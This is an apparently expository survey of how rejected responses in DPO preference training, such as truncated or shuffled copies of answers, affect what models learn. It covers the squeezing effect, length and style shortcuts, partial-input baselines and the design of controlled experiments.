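Lowering the probability of a likely mistake makes all the alternatives more likely. But if the mistake was already improbable, only the model's most likely output gains probability and the other reasonable choices lose it, which researchers call the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the effect gets stronger as the rejected text becomes less probable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to "easy negatives" and adds that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress them enough.

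The effect should differ between truncation and shuffling. At the cut in a truncated pair, DPO raises the next word's raw score as much as it lowers the end token's. All other raw scores stay the same, so there is no squeezing at that position. The same is true at the first word where a shuffled copy differs from the original. After that word, the copy contains contexts that never occur in the chosen answer, such as s1 following s4, so DPO lowers the copy's words there without raising any chosen word in the same context. The model rarely produces such contexts itself, but it uses the same parameters everywhere, so the changes can spread to ordinary answers.

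Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how far such changes can go. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on Anthropic's dialogues, whose rejected responses are not deliberately damaged. After DPO, the log-probability of the chosen responses had fallen by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. Rejected responses had fallen by 26.35 and unrelated ones by 27.55. The margin between chosen and rejected responses looked good throughout. With β at 0.1, a pair with that gap of 14.45 would still have a weight of 0.19, so DPO would continue to widen the gap.

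Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where *s* is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. If *s* is well below 0.10, *g* is close to zero and the push almost stops. With this change, chosen responses gained 1.17 and unrelated ones lost only 1.42. *DPO-Shift*, which weakens the rejected side for all pairs alike, did little better than plain DPO in the same test, with chosen responses losing 10.60.

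However, this gate would probably miss shuffled answers. Most words in a shuffled copy are still easy to predict from the words just before them. If the original's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.35, a copy 500 million times less probable has a mean of about 0.27, and *g* stays very close to 1. Mouiche and Bahi also tried a version based on the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which should be more sensitive to a few badly placed words.

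In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho and colleagues replace the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. When the two are weighted equally, DPO's push against the rejected response starts at half its usual strength and falls to 9% once the response is ten times less likely than under the reference model. This limits how far DPO can push down an improbable negative, but a badly scrambled answer still starts with as much influence as a realistic one.

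### What can a model learn from a mistake it doesn't make?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the model that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The formula is still a useful guide, even though a damaged copy isn't independent of its original. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to two-part questions leave out the second part. If such answers make up 10% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, then training with β at 1 reduces their share of the model's answers from 20% to 4%. But if only one in a million of the model's answers has its sentences in a random order, eliminating such answers would improve only one answer in a million.

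Developers who use shuffled negatives hope that a model trained to avoid scrambled answers will also learn to avoid smaller faults. Results from story evaluators give little reason to expect this. One such evaluator, UNION, was trained on random shuffles but was poor at detecting when two events were in the wrong order.

Di and colleagues similarly object to negatives that break the logical structure of a solution, because a reward model can easily detect them. To get wrong solutions that looked right, they used reinforcement learning with a reversed reward, which favoured wrong answers if the format was correct and both a reward model and a language-model judge rated the reasoning highly. They then used DPO to further train three models that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. The table gives averages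 over seven benchmarks.

| Rejected responses used in DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Wrong solutions from ordinary sampling | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Solutions by a generator trained with a judge's ratings | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| Plausible wrong solutions | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Only the plausible solutions improved all three models, by just 0.2 to 0.6 points. The other kinds of negative made the models worse, which is a clearer result. These included wrong solutions from ordinary sampling, so a model's mistake isn't necessarily a good negative. Di and colleagues think many of these mistakes were too obvious.

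In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined how bad a rejected response should be. They had four models write 200 answers to each prompt, scored the answers with a reward model, and tried 21 combinations of chosen and rejected scores. The rejected responses that worked best usually scored about two standard deviations below the average, which is roughly the fifth-worst of 200 answers if scores are normally distributed. Pairing the very best answers with the very worst gave the lowest training loss but weaker models. Pairs with nearly equal scores also did badly. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% with one of the best combinations, compared with 34.63% when both responses scored well above average.

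If the same holds for damaged text, a full shuffle probably does too much damage to make a good negative, and cutting only a closing remark probably does too little. But the comparison is loose, because reward-model scores of a model's own answers don't measure how badly a text has been damaged.

### How much does the choice of negative matter?

The chosen response usually matters more than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* paired each prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset with responses at five quality levels, as scored by a reward model, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

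| Quality of the varied response | Rejected response varied, best one chosen | Chosen response varied, worst one rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. The worst rejected responses gave the best results in this experiment, which seems to conflict with *Finding the Sweet Spot*. The two results may be compatible, because the worst of five responses is usually much less extreme than the worst of 200. *Finding the Sweet Spot* itself recommends using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response.

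The paper also compared DPO with ordinary next-word training on the chosen responses. When the rejected responses came from the model being trained, DPO scored 37.6% and next-word training 35.8%. On another dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. Much of the gain from preference pairs may therefore come from the chosen responses. This could also explain why Feng and colleagues' truncated copies did about as well as answers to unrelated prompts.

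However, the source of the rejected response may matter more than its quality. When the researchers mixed in 10% of data with rejected responses written by the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share gave 39.2%. With poor chosen responses, a 10% share added only 1.9 points, so the model's own rejected responses helped more when the chosen responses were good.

Rejected responses may also matter more on unfamiliar tasks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the chosen responses in DPO drive most of the learning on data like the training data, while the rejected responses shape behaviour on other data later in training. A test on familiar prompts could therefore miss some of a negative's effects, good or bad.

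### Can synthetic negatives match real mistakes?

Some developers think so, provided that the synthetic mistakes are subtle. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, trained a model to reason about sounds. They had three objections to using its own mistakes as negatives:

- The model didn't reliably produce wrong reasoning.
- Its mistakes weren't varied enough.
- A dataset built on one model's mistakes might not suit other models.

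For one audio dataset, a language model wrote the negatives. It received the correct reasoning and a detailed description of the recording, and was asked for a wrong version of similar length and format in which the listener had misheard or misread some detail. The language model wrote these negatives to be plausible, which a program that cuts or shuffles text can't ensure. Training on the whole dataset raised a model's accuracy on one test of audio understanding from 71.5% to 78.2%. But the dataset also had richer descriptions of the recordings and harder questions, so the negatives may not account for much of the gain.

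A rule can achieve some of the same subtlety if the answer has a clear structure. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained models to compare two accounts of the same event and list the statements that agree, that conflict, or that appear in only one account. For the rejected responses, they first looked for suitable mistakes by a weaker model, Llama 3.2 1B. Where they found none, a program removed, added or replaced a few items in the correct list. It took the wrong items from the same pair of accounts, so they were on topic. About half of the negatives were replacements, which keep the number of items the same and so make length less useful for telling negatives from correct lists.

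The results were mixed. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, compared with the best result from prompting alone.

| Training | Agreeing statements | Conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 22.7 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 |
| Next-word training on correct lists | 60.0 | 50.8 |

DPO made three of the four models worse at finding conflicts. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that pairs differing in only a few items may give too weak a signal. Next-word training used a learning rate 40 times higher, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to DPO. They also didn't test the program's negatives separately from the weaker model's mistakes, so it is unclear which kind helped more.

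### When is rule-made damage likely to help?

The evidence is strongest that negatives made by rule help when the model already makes the mistake they imitate. Seo and colleagues' repetitions imitated a very common fault, and they helped with two of the three ways of generating answers in the table above. Vajda and colleagues' natural truncations also fit this pattern, although the rest of their data could explain the improvement. A developer can check for such mistakes before training by sampling a few hundred answers and counting how many stop too early or put dependent steps in the wrong order. If none do, training on these negatives has little to correct.

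Negatives made by rule may work best when the damage is mild but real, though this is inferred from results on model-written negatives. Di and colleagues got consistent gains only from plausible mistakes, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* found that the worst answers and those almost as good as the preferred one were both poor choices. For the kettle answer, a rule could cut the text after s4, which leaves half the question unanswered, or swap two steps that depend on each other. Nobody has yet tested whether the best amount of damage is the same for negatives made by rule.

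**When damaged answers are a small part of a mixed dataset.** This is also an inference, and the weakest of the three. A small share limits the harm from false negatives, shortcuts and squeezing, while the other pairs can teach distinctions that a rule can't produce. The gain from adding 10% of a model's own responses shows that a small share can have a large effect, but those responses weren't made by rule. Feng and colleagues, and Hossain and Karmaker, used mixtures that included rule-made negatives, but neither group varied the share.

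## How can one test whether a model learned more than length and fluency cues?

The most direct test uses pairs of answers in which superficial cues such as length and fluency are missing or favor the wrong answer. A model that still ranks the complete or well-ordered answer higher has learned something beyond those cues. Researchers have run such tests on reward models and text classifiers, and many of these models did far worse once the cues stopped helping. Nobody seems to have tested a model trained with truncated or shuffled negatives this way, so the tests below adapt existing designs to such models.

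### Which shortcuts does each negative offer?

The third column gives the smallest part of the answers from which a classifier could pick the chosen one.

| Negative | Cue | Where the cue shows | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | The rejected answer is shorter | The two lengths | Pair a short complete answer with a longer incomplete one |
| Truncated in mid-sentence | No final full stop | Last token | Cut at a sentence boundary |
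| Truncated | No closing formula, such as "I hope this helps" | Last sentence | Drop a required part from the middle and keep the ending |
| Shuffled | An odd first word, such as "Then" | First sentence | Shuffle only the interior sentences |
| Shuffled | A pronoun with nothing to refer to | Two or three neighbouring sentences | Repair the wording after reordering |
| Shuffled list | Numbers out of sequence | The numbers | Renumber the steps |

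Most of these controls remove one cue and leave others. Removing a part from the middle of an answer, for example, preserves the ending but still makes the answer shorter.

### How much can a classifier predict from the cue alone?

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a partial-input baseline as a model trained from scratch and tested on only a chosen part of each example. If it does well, the dataset can be solved in a way that nobody intended.

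When each pair consists of a complete answer and a truncated copy of it, an untrained rule that always picks the longer text is right every time. A reward model's 99% accuracy on such pairs therefore doesn't show that it can recognize an unfinished answer.

In ordinary preference data, length is a weaker cue but still useful. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared a rule that always chooses the longer answer with reward models trained on the full text.

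| Dataset | Always choose the longer answer | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD (synthetic dialogue) | 63.1% | 80% |

Guessing would score 50%, so predicting from length alone gives 44% to 50% of the reward models' advantage over guessing. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward models' accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop using length.

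Length isn't always the strongest cue. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people chose the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A classifier given only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1 out of 100, while one given only the names of the systems that wrote them scored 65.5. A trained model with 7 billion parameters, given the text, video and sound, scored only slightly higher, at 66.8. This model didn't receive the names, but they could be inferred from the writing style, since a simple word-count classifier identified the system from the text 99.5% of the time.

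If people write the chosen answers and a language model writes or repairs the rejected ones, a model trained on these pairs can learn to separate them by writing style. The same language model should therefore rewrite both.

For truncated and shuffled pairs, the most useful partial inputs to test are the last token, the first sentence, and the answer without its question. Openings can be informative even in ordinary data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, reward models trained on only the first tenth of each response averaged 70.5% accuracy across four qualities, compared with 88% for full responses.

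Removing the question is a good way to test whether a classifier has learned to judge completeness. Nothing in the kettle answer cut after s4 shows that it is incomplete, so once length no longer helps, a classifier that isn't given the question should do little better than chance. If it does as well as one that is given the question, the answers still contain some other cue.

Some reward models can choose between answers almost as well without seeing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% when the reward model received the problem, and to 66.1% when it didn't. Changing the numbers in the problem disturbed the scores more than removing the problem, so the model did use the problem when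 it had one. It may have managed without the problem because worked solutions often restate it, whereas an answer that omits half of a question usually gives no hint of the missing half.

A developer can also use partial-input baselines to reject bad data before training. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends this and cites work by Namjoo and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their classifier received six features of the answers, such as length and negation, but not the question. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, it ranked the correct one higher 71.5% of the time. After they removed the pairs in which these features most clearly revealed the correct answer, this fell to 52.8%.

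### What a partial-input baseline can't tell you

A low score from a model that sees only part of each example doesn't prove that the data is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built a dataset in which two code words, one in each half of the example, revealed the label only when read together. Shuffling can create the same problem. If a shuffled numbered list keeps its first and last steps in place, neither of those steps reveals the shuffling, but the full sequence of numbers, such as 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, does.

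A high score from a partial-input model does not prove that a model given the full input uses the same shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested full-input models on examples edited so that a partial-input model would get them wrong, and they got most of them right.

One can test whether a trained model depends on a cue by removing the cue from an example and checking whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this with a language model that edits out a cue while preserving the meaning. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six, so the data alone doesn't determine which shortcuts a model will learn.

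One can run the same test on a shuffled pair by deleting "Then" from the start of the shuffled kettle answer and measuring the margin again. If most of the margin disappears, the model was relying on that word.

### Kettle answers without the usual cues

These versions of the kettle answer avoid several cues at once.

| Test answer | Text | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Part missing, same length | Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. Bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour. The acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale during that time. Thick deposits may still be visible after an hour, especially around the heating element. Do this every two months, or monthly if your water is hard. | It never says to rinse the kettle |
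| Short but complete | Boil equal parts water and white vinegar, wait an hour, then pour it out and boil fresh water twice. Repeat every two months, or monthly with hard water. | Nothing |
| Reordered and repaired | Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. Pour the liquid away and boil fresh water twice to remove the taste. Then bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour. The acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale during that time. Do this every two months, or monthly if your water is hard. | The vinegar goes down the drain before it can work |

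The first has as many words as the original answer. The second has 28 words, and the test pairs it with the version cut after s4, which has 50 words but doesn't say how often to descale. The third has the same words as the original, with "Then" moved from one sentence to another. Its first and last sentences haven't moved, and every sentence follows smoothly from the one before, so a reader has to follow the procedure to see the mistake.

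Repairing a reordered text usually takes more than moving one word. In *NAREOR*, Gangal, Feng and colleagues (2021) had people rewrite 1,000 five-sentence stories in a different order while keeping the plot. For 200 of them, they marked which edits the new order had required.

| Edit | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Adding or changing time expressions, such as "earlier" | 85.5% |
| Changing who or what a word refers to, such as "he" to "Jimmy" | 71.5% |
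| Changing the tense, such as "bought" to "had bought" | 64.0% |
| Spelling out something the original left unsaid | 27.5% |

About nine in ten stories needed at least two kinds of edit, so a program that only replaces pronouns would leave many other clues.

Models trained to put sentences in order did poorly on the repaired stories. Gangal and colleagues measured the Kendall's τ between the predicted order and the order in the text. For a model trained on similar stories, τ fell from 0.75 on the originals to 0.03 on the repaired versions. The model had probably learned the order in which events usually happen, and couldn't use phrases such as "earlier" to tell when a story departed from that order.

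Repairing reordered stories has two drawbacks. The rewritten stories were about 1.2 times as long as the originals, which brings back a length cue, this time with the negatives longer. Readers also rated their coherence nearly as high, at 3.72 out of 5 compared with 4.0 for the originals, and found them more interesting, so many would be false negatives, good stories labeled as bad. Repaired reorderings are therefore better suited to procedures, explanations and proofs, where rewording can't fix the harm done by a wrong order.

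### A test set that crosses completeness with length

The controls are more informative together. The table shows the accuracy of five simple rules on six kinds of pair, assuming each rule guesses when its cue doesn't distinguish the answers. In the repaired pairs, both answers have the same length.

| Test pair | Pick the longer answer | Pick the one that ends with a full stop | Pick the one with a normal first word | Check coverage of the question | Check the order of steps |
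|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in mid-sentence | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Cut at a sentence boundary | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Part missing, same length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Complete answer is shorter | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Shuffled, with an odd first word | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Reordered and repaired | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two rows can't distinguish a model that checks coverage from one that picks the longer answer. The fourth row separates them completely.

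Real classifiers sometimes come close to these extremes. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) tested RoBERTa on whether one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. The model was right 98.7% of the time when the second sentence did follow, and 7.4% of the time when it didn't. For example, it treated "The doctor advised the president" as following from "The president advised the doctor", which contains the same words.

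Most models fall somewhere in between, and a little arithmetic helps to interpret their scores. Suppose a model judges a share *c* of pairs correctly by their content, decides a share *l* by length, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{longer}} = \frac{1 + c + l}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{shorter}} = \frac{1 + c - l}{2},$$

where the subscript says whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1 gives *c*, and their difference gives *l*.

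The best-known test set of this kind, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tests correctness rather than completeness and varies length separately. It contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The same language model wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers, which reduces the style cue that Yang and colleagues found. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a wrong one of equal length, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one. A leading reward model of the time scored only 46.6% on pairs in which style favoured the incorrect answer.

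In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used this test set to reduce a reward model's dependence on style. They reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. The last two columns apply the formula above to their results, with *l* covering formatting as well as length.

| Training data | Style favours the correct answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer | Decided by content (*c*) | Decided by style (*l*) |
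|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 30% | 45% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 30% | 17% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so it would not have shown the improvement. By this estimate, the model relied much less on style but became no better at judging content. The formula is approximate, and predicts 65% accuracy for the original model on pairs with the same style, when the actual figure was 70.6%. Wang and colleagues also chose the weights using this benchmark, so reliance on style may fall less on other data.

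Success on the reversed pairs alone doesn't show that a model learned more than these cues, because a model that always picks the shorter answer would get them all right. Yang and colleagues saw a mild version of this when a model they had trained not to use length or the writer's identity scored 58.4 on pairs where the usual cue was wrong, but only 46.2 overall.

A developer can build reversed pairs, in which the shorter response is better, or find them in existing data. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred one response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Such pairs are realistic, but people may have preferred the shorter answer for reasons other than completeness. Constructed pairs avoid this problem if someone checks that the short answer still contains everything the question requires.

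For a DPO model, these tests should compare the log-ratios of the two answers, as the DPO margin does. Comparing raw probabilities would usually favour the shorter answer, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole.

The end token's probability gives a more direct test of completeness. One can measure it after s4, before and after training, both with the full kettle question and without "how often". If the model learned to check the answer against the question, training should lower the probability much more with the full question. If the probability falls about equally in both cases, the model has mostly learned to keep writing.

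### What to measure in the model's own answers

A model can recognize the better of two answers without writing better ones, so a developer also needs to examine what it writes. Five measurements cover most of what these negative examples are meant to change.

The simplest test is to measure how often the model leaves an answer unfinished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts an answer as truncated if no end token appears within the length limit. This detects answers that run on too long but misses those that stop too soon. Answers that stop mid-sentence, and answers that end properly but leave part of the question unanswered, need separate counts.

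Measuring coverage requires a list of the points each prompt asks for. For the kettle question, the list might contain filling, boiling and waiting, rinsing, and how often to repeat the treatment. Recall is the share of listed points that the answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer's points that are on the list. Hossain and Karmaker scored their models' lists this way, counting an item as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. Free-form answers can express the same point in many ways, so a person or a language model should check each item. An automatic judge should be given the list, because judges asked for an overall rating often miss deleted text.

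A model can raise its average coverage just by writing long answers more often. Suppose short answers cover 60% of what was asked and long ones cover 90%. If training raises the share of long answers from a third to two-thirds, average coverage rises from 70% to 80%, even though coverage at any given length hasn't changed. The extra length is worthwhile if the questions needed it. One can check this by taking only the answers that cover everything and comparing their length before and after training. If they have grown longer, the model has also learned to pad.

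Singhal and colleagues made a similar comparison after reinforcement learning. They grouped answers into 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. These rises accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers.

Human readers should check for order errors, at least until someone shows that automatic judges can detect small ones. The readers should see only answers whose steps depend on one another, and they shouldn't know which model wrote them. They should mark each step that comes before something it depends on, rather than rate overall coherence, because an overall rating would mix order with style.

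The length-controlled win rate is a useful check on general quality, but it isn't evidence of completeness. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to report average length alongside it. Training on GPT-4o's preferences made one model's answers about 200 characters longer than those of a comparable model, and according to the paper, the length correction may explain its low score. Uncontrolled win rates are less reliable because training for length alone can raise them. Singhal and colleagues trained a model on WebGPT with a reward based only on length, and a simulated judge preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when they used a learned reward model.

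### Which experiment would isolate the negatives' effect?

The experiment should change only the rejected answers. Every version needs the same prompts and, above all, the same chosen answers, as well as the same β, learning rate and number of training steps. In this design, 90% of the pairs are identical in every version and the other 10% have one of these kinds of rejected answer:

| Version | Rejected answers in the varied 10% | What the comparison shows |
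|---|---|---|
| A | The model's ordinary answers | The baseline for all other versions |
| B | Truncated copies with an end token | B against A: the total effect of truncated negatives |
| C | Complete answers as short as those in B | C against B: how much of the effect is due to length |
| D | Answers as long as the chosen one, with a part missing | D against A: whether pairs can teach completeness without a length cue |
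| E | Good answers to other prompts | E against B: whether any bad answer would do as well |
| F | Copies with their interior sentences shuffled | F against A: the effect of shuffled negatives |
| G | Reordered copies with repaired wording | G against F: whether the subtler damage teaches more about order |

Version C deliberately trains on false negatives, which should teach the model to write longer answers but nothing about completeness. If its answers become as complete as those from B, the truncated copies probably helped because they were shorter. Version E is worth including because answers to other prompts worked about as well as truncated copies in the experiment with OpenLlama-3B. An eighth version, with ordinary next-word training on the chosen answers, would show whether the rejected answers are needed.

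The effects may be small, so the test needs plenty of prompts. If the rate of unfinished answers fell from 5% to 3%, with 1,000 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.7 percentage points. Results also vary between training runs, so comparing a single run of each version could easily rank them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with five random seeds, and accuracy on one part of the benchmark had a standard deviation of 3 points.
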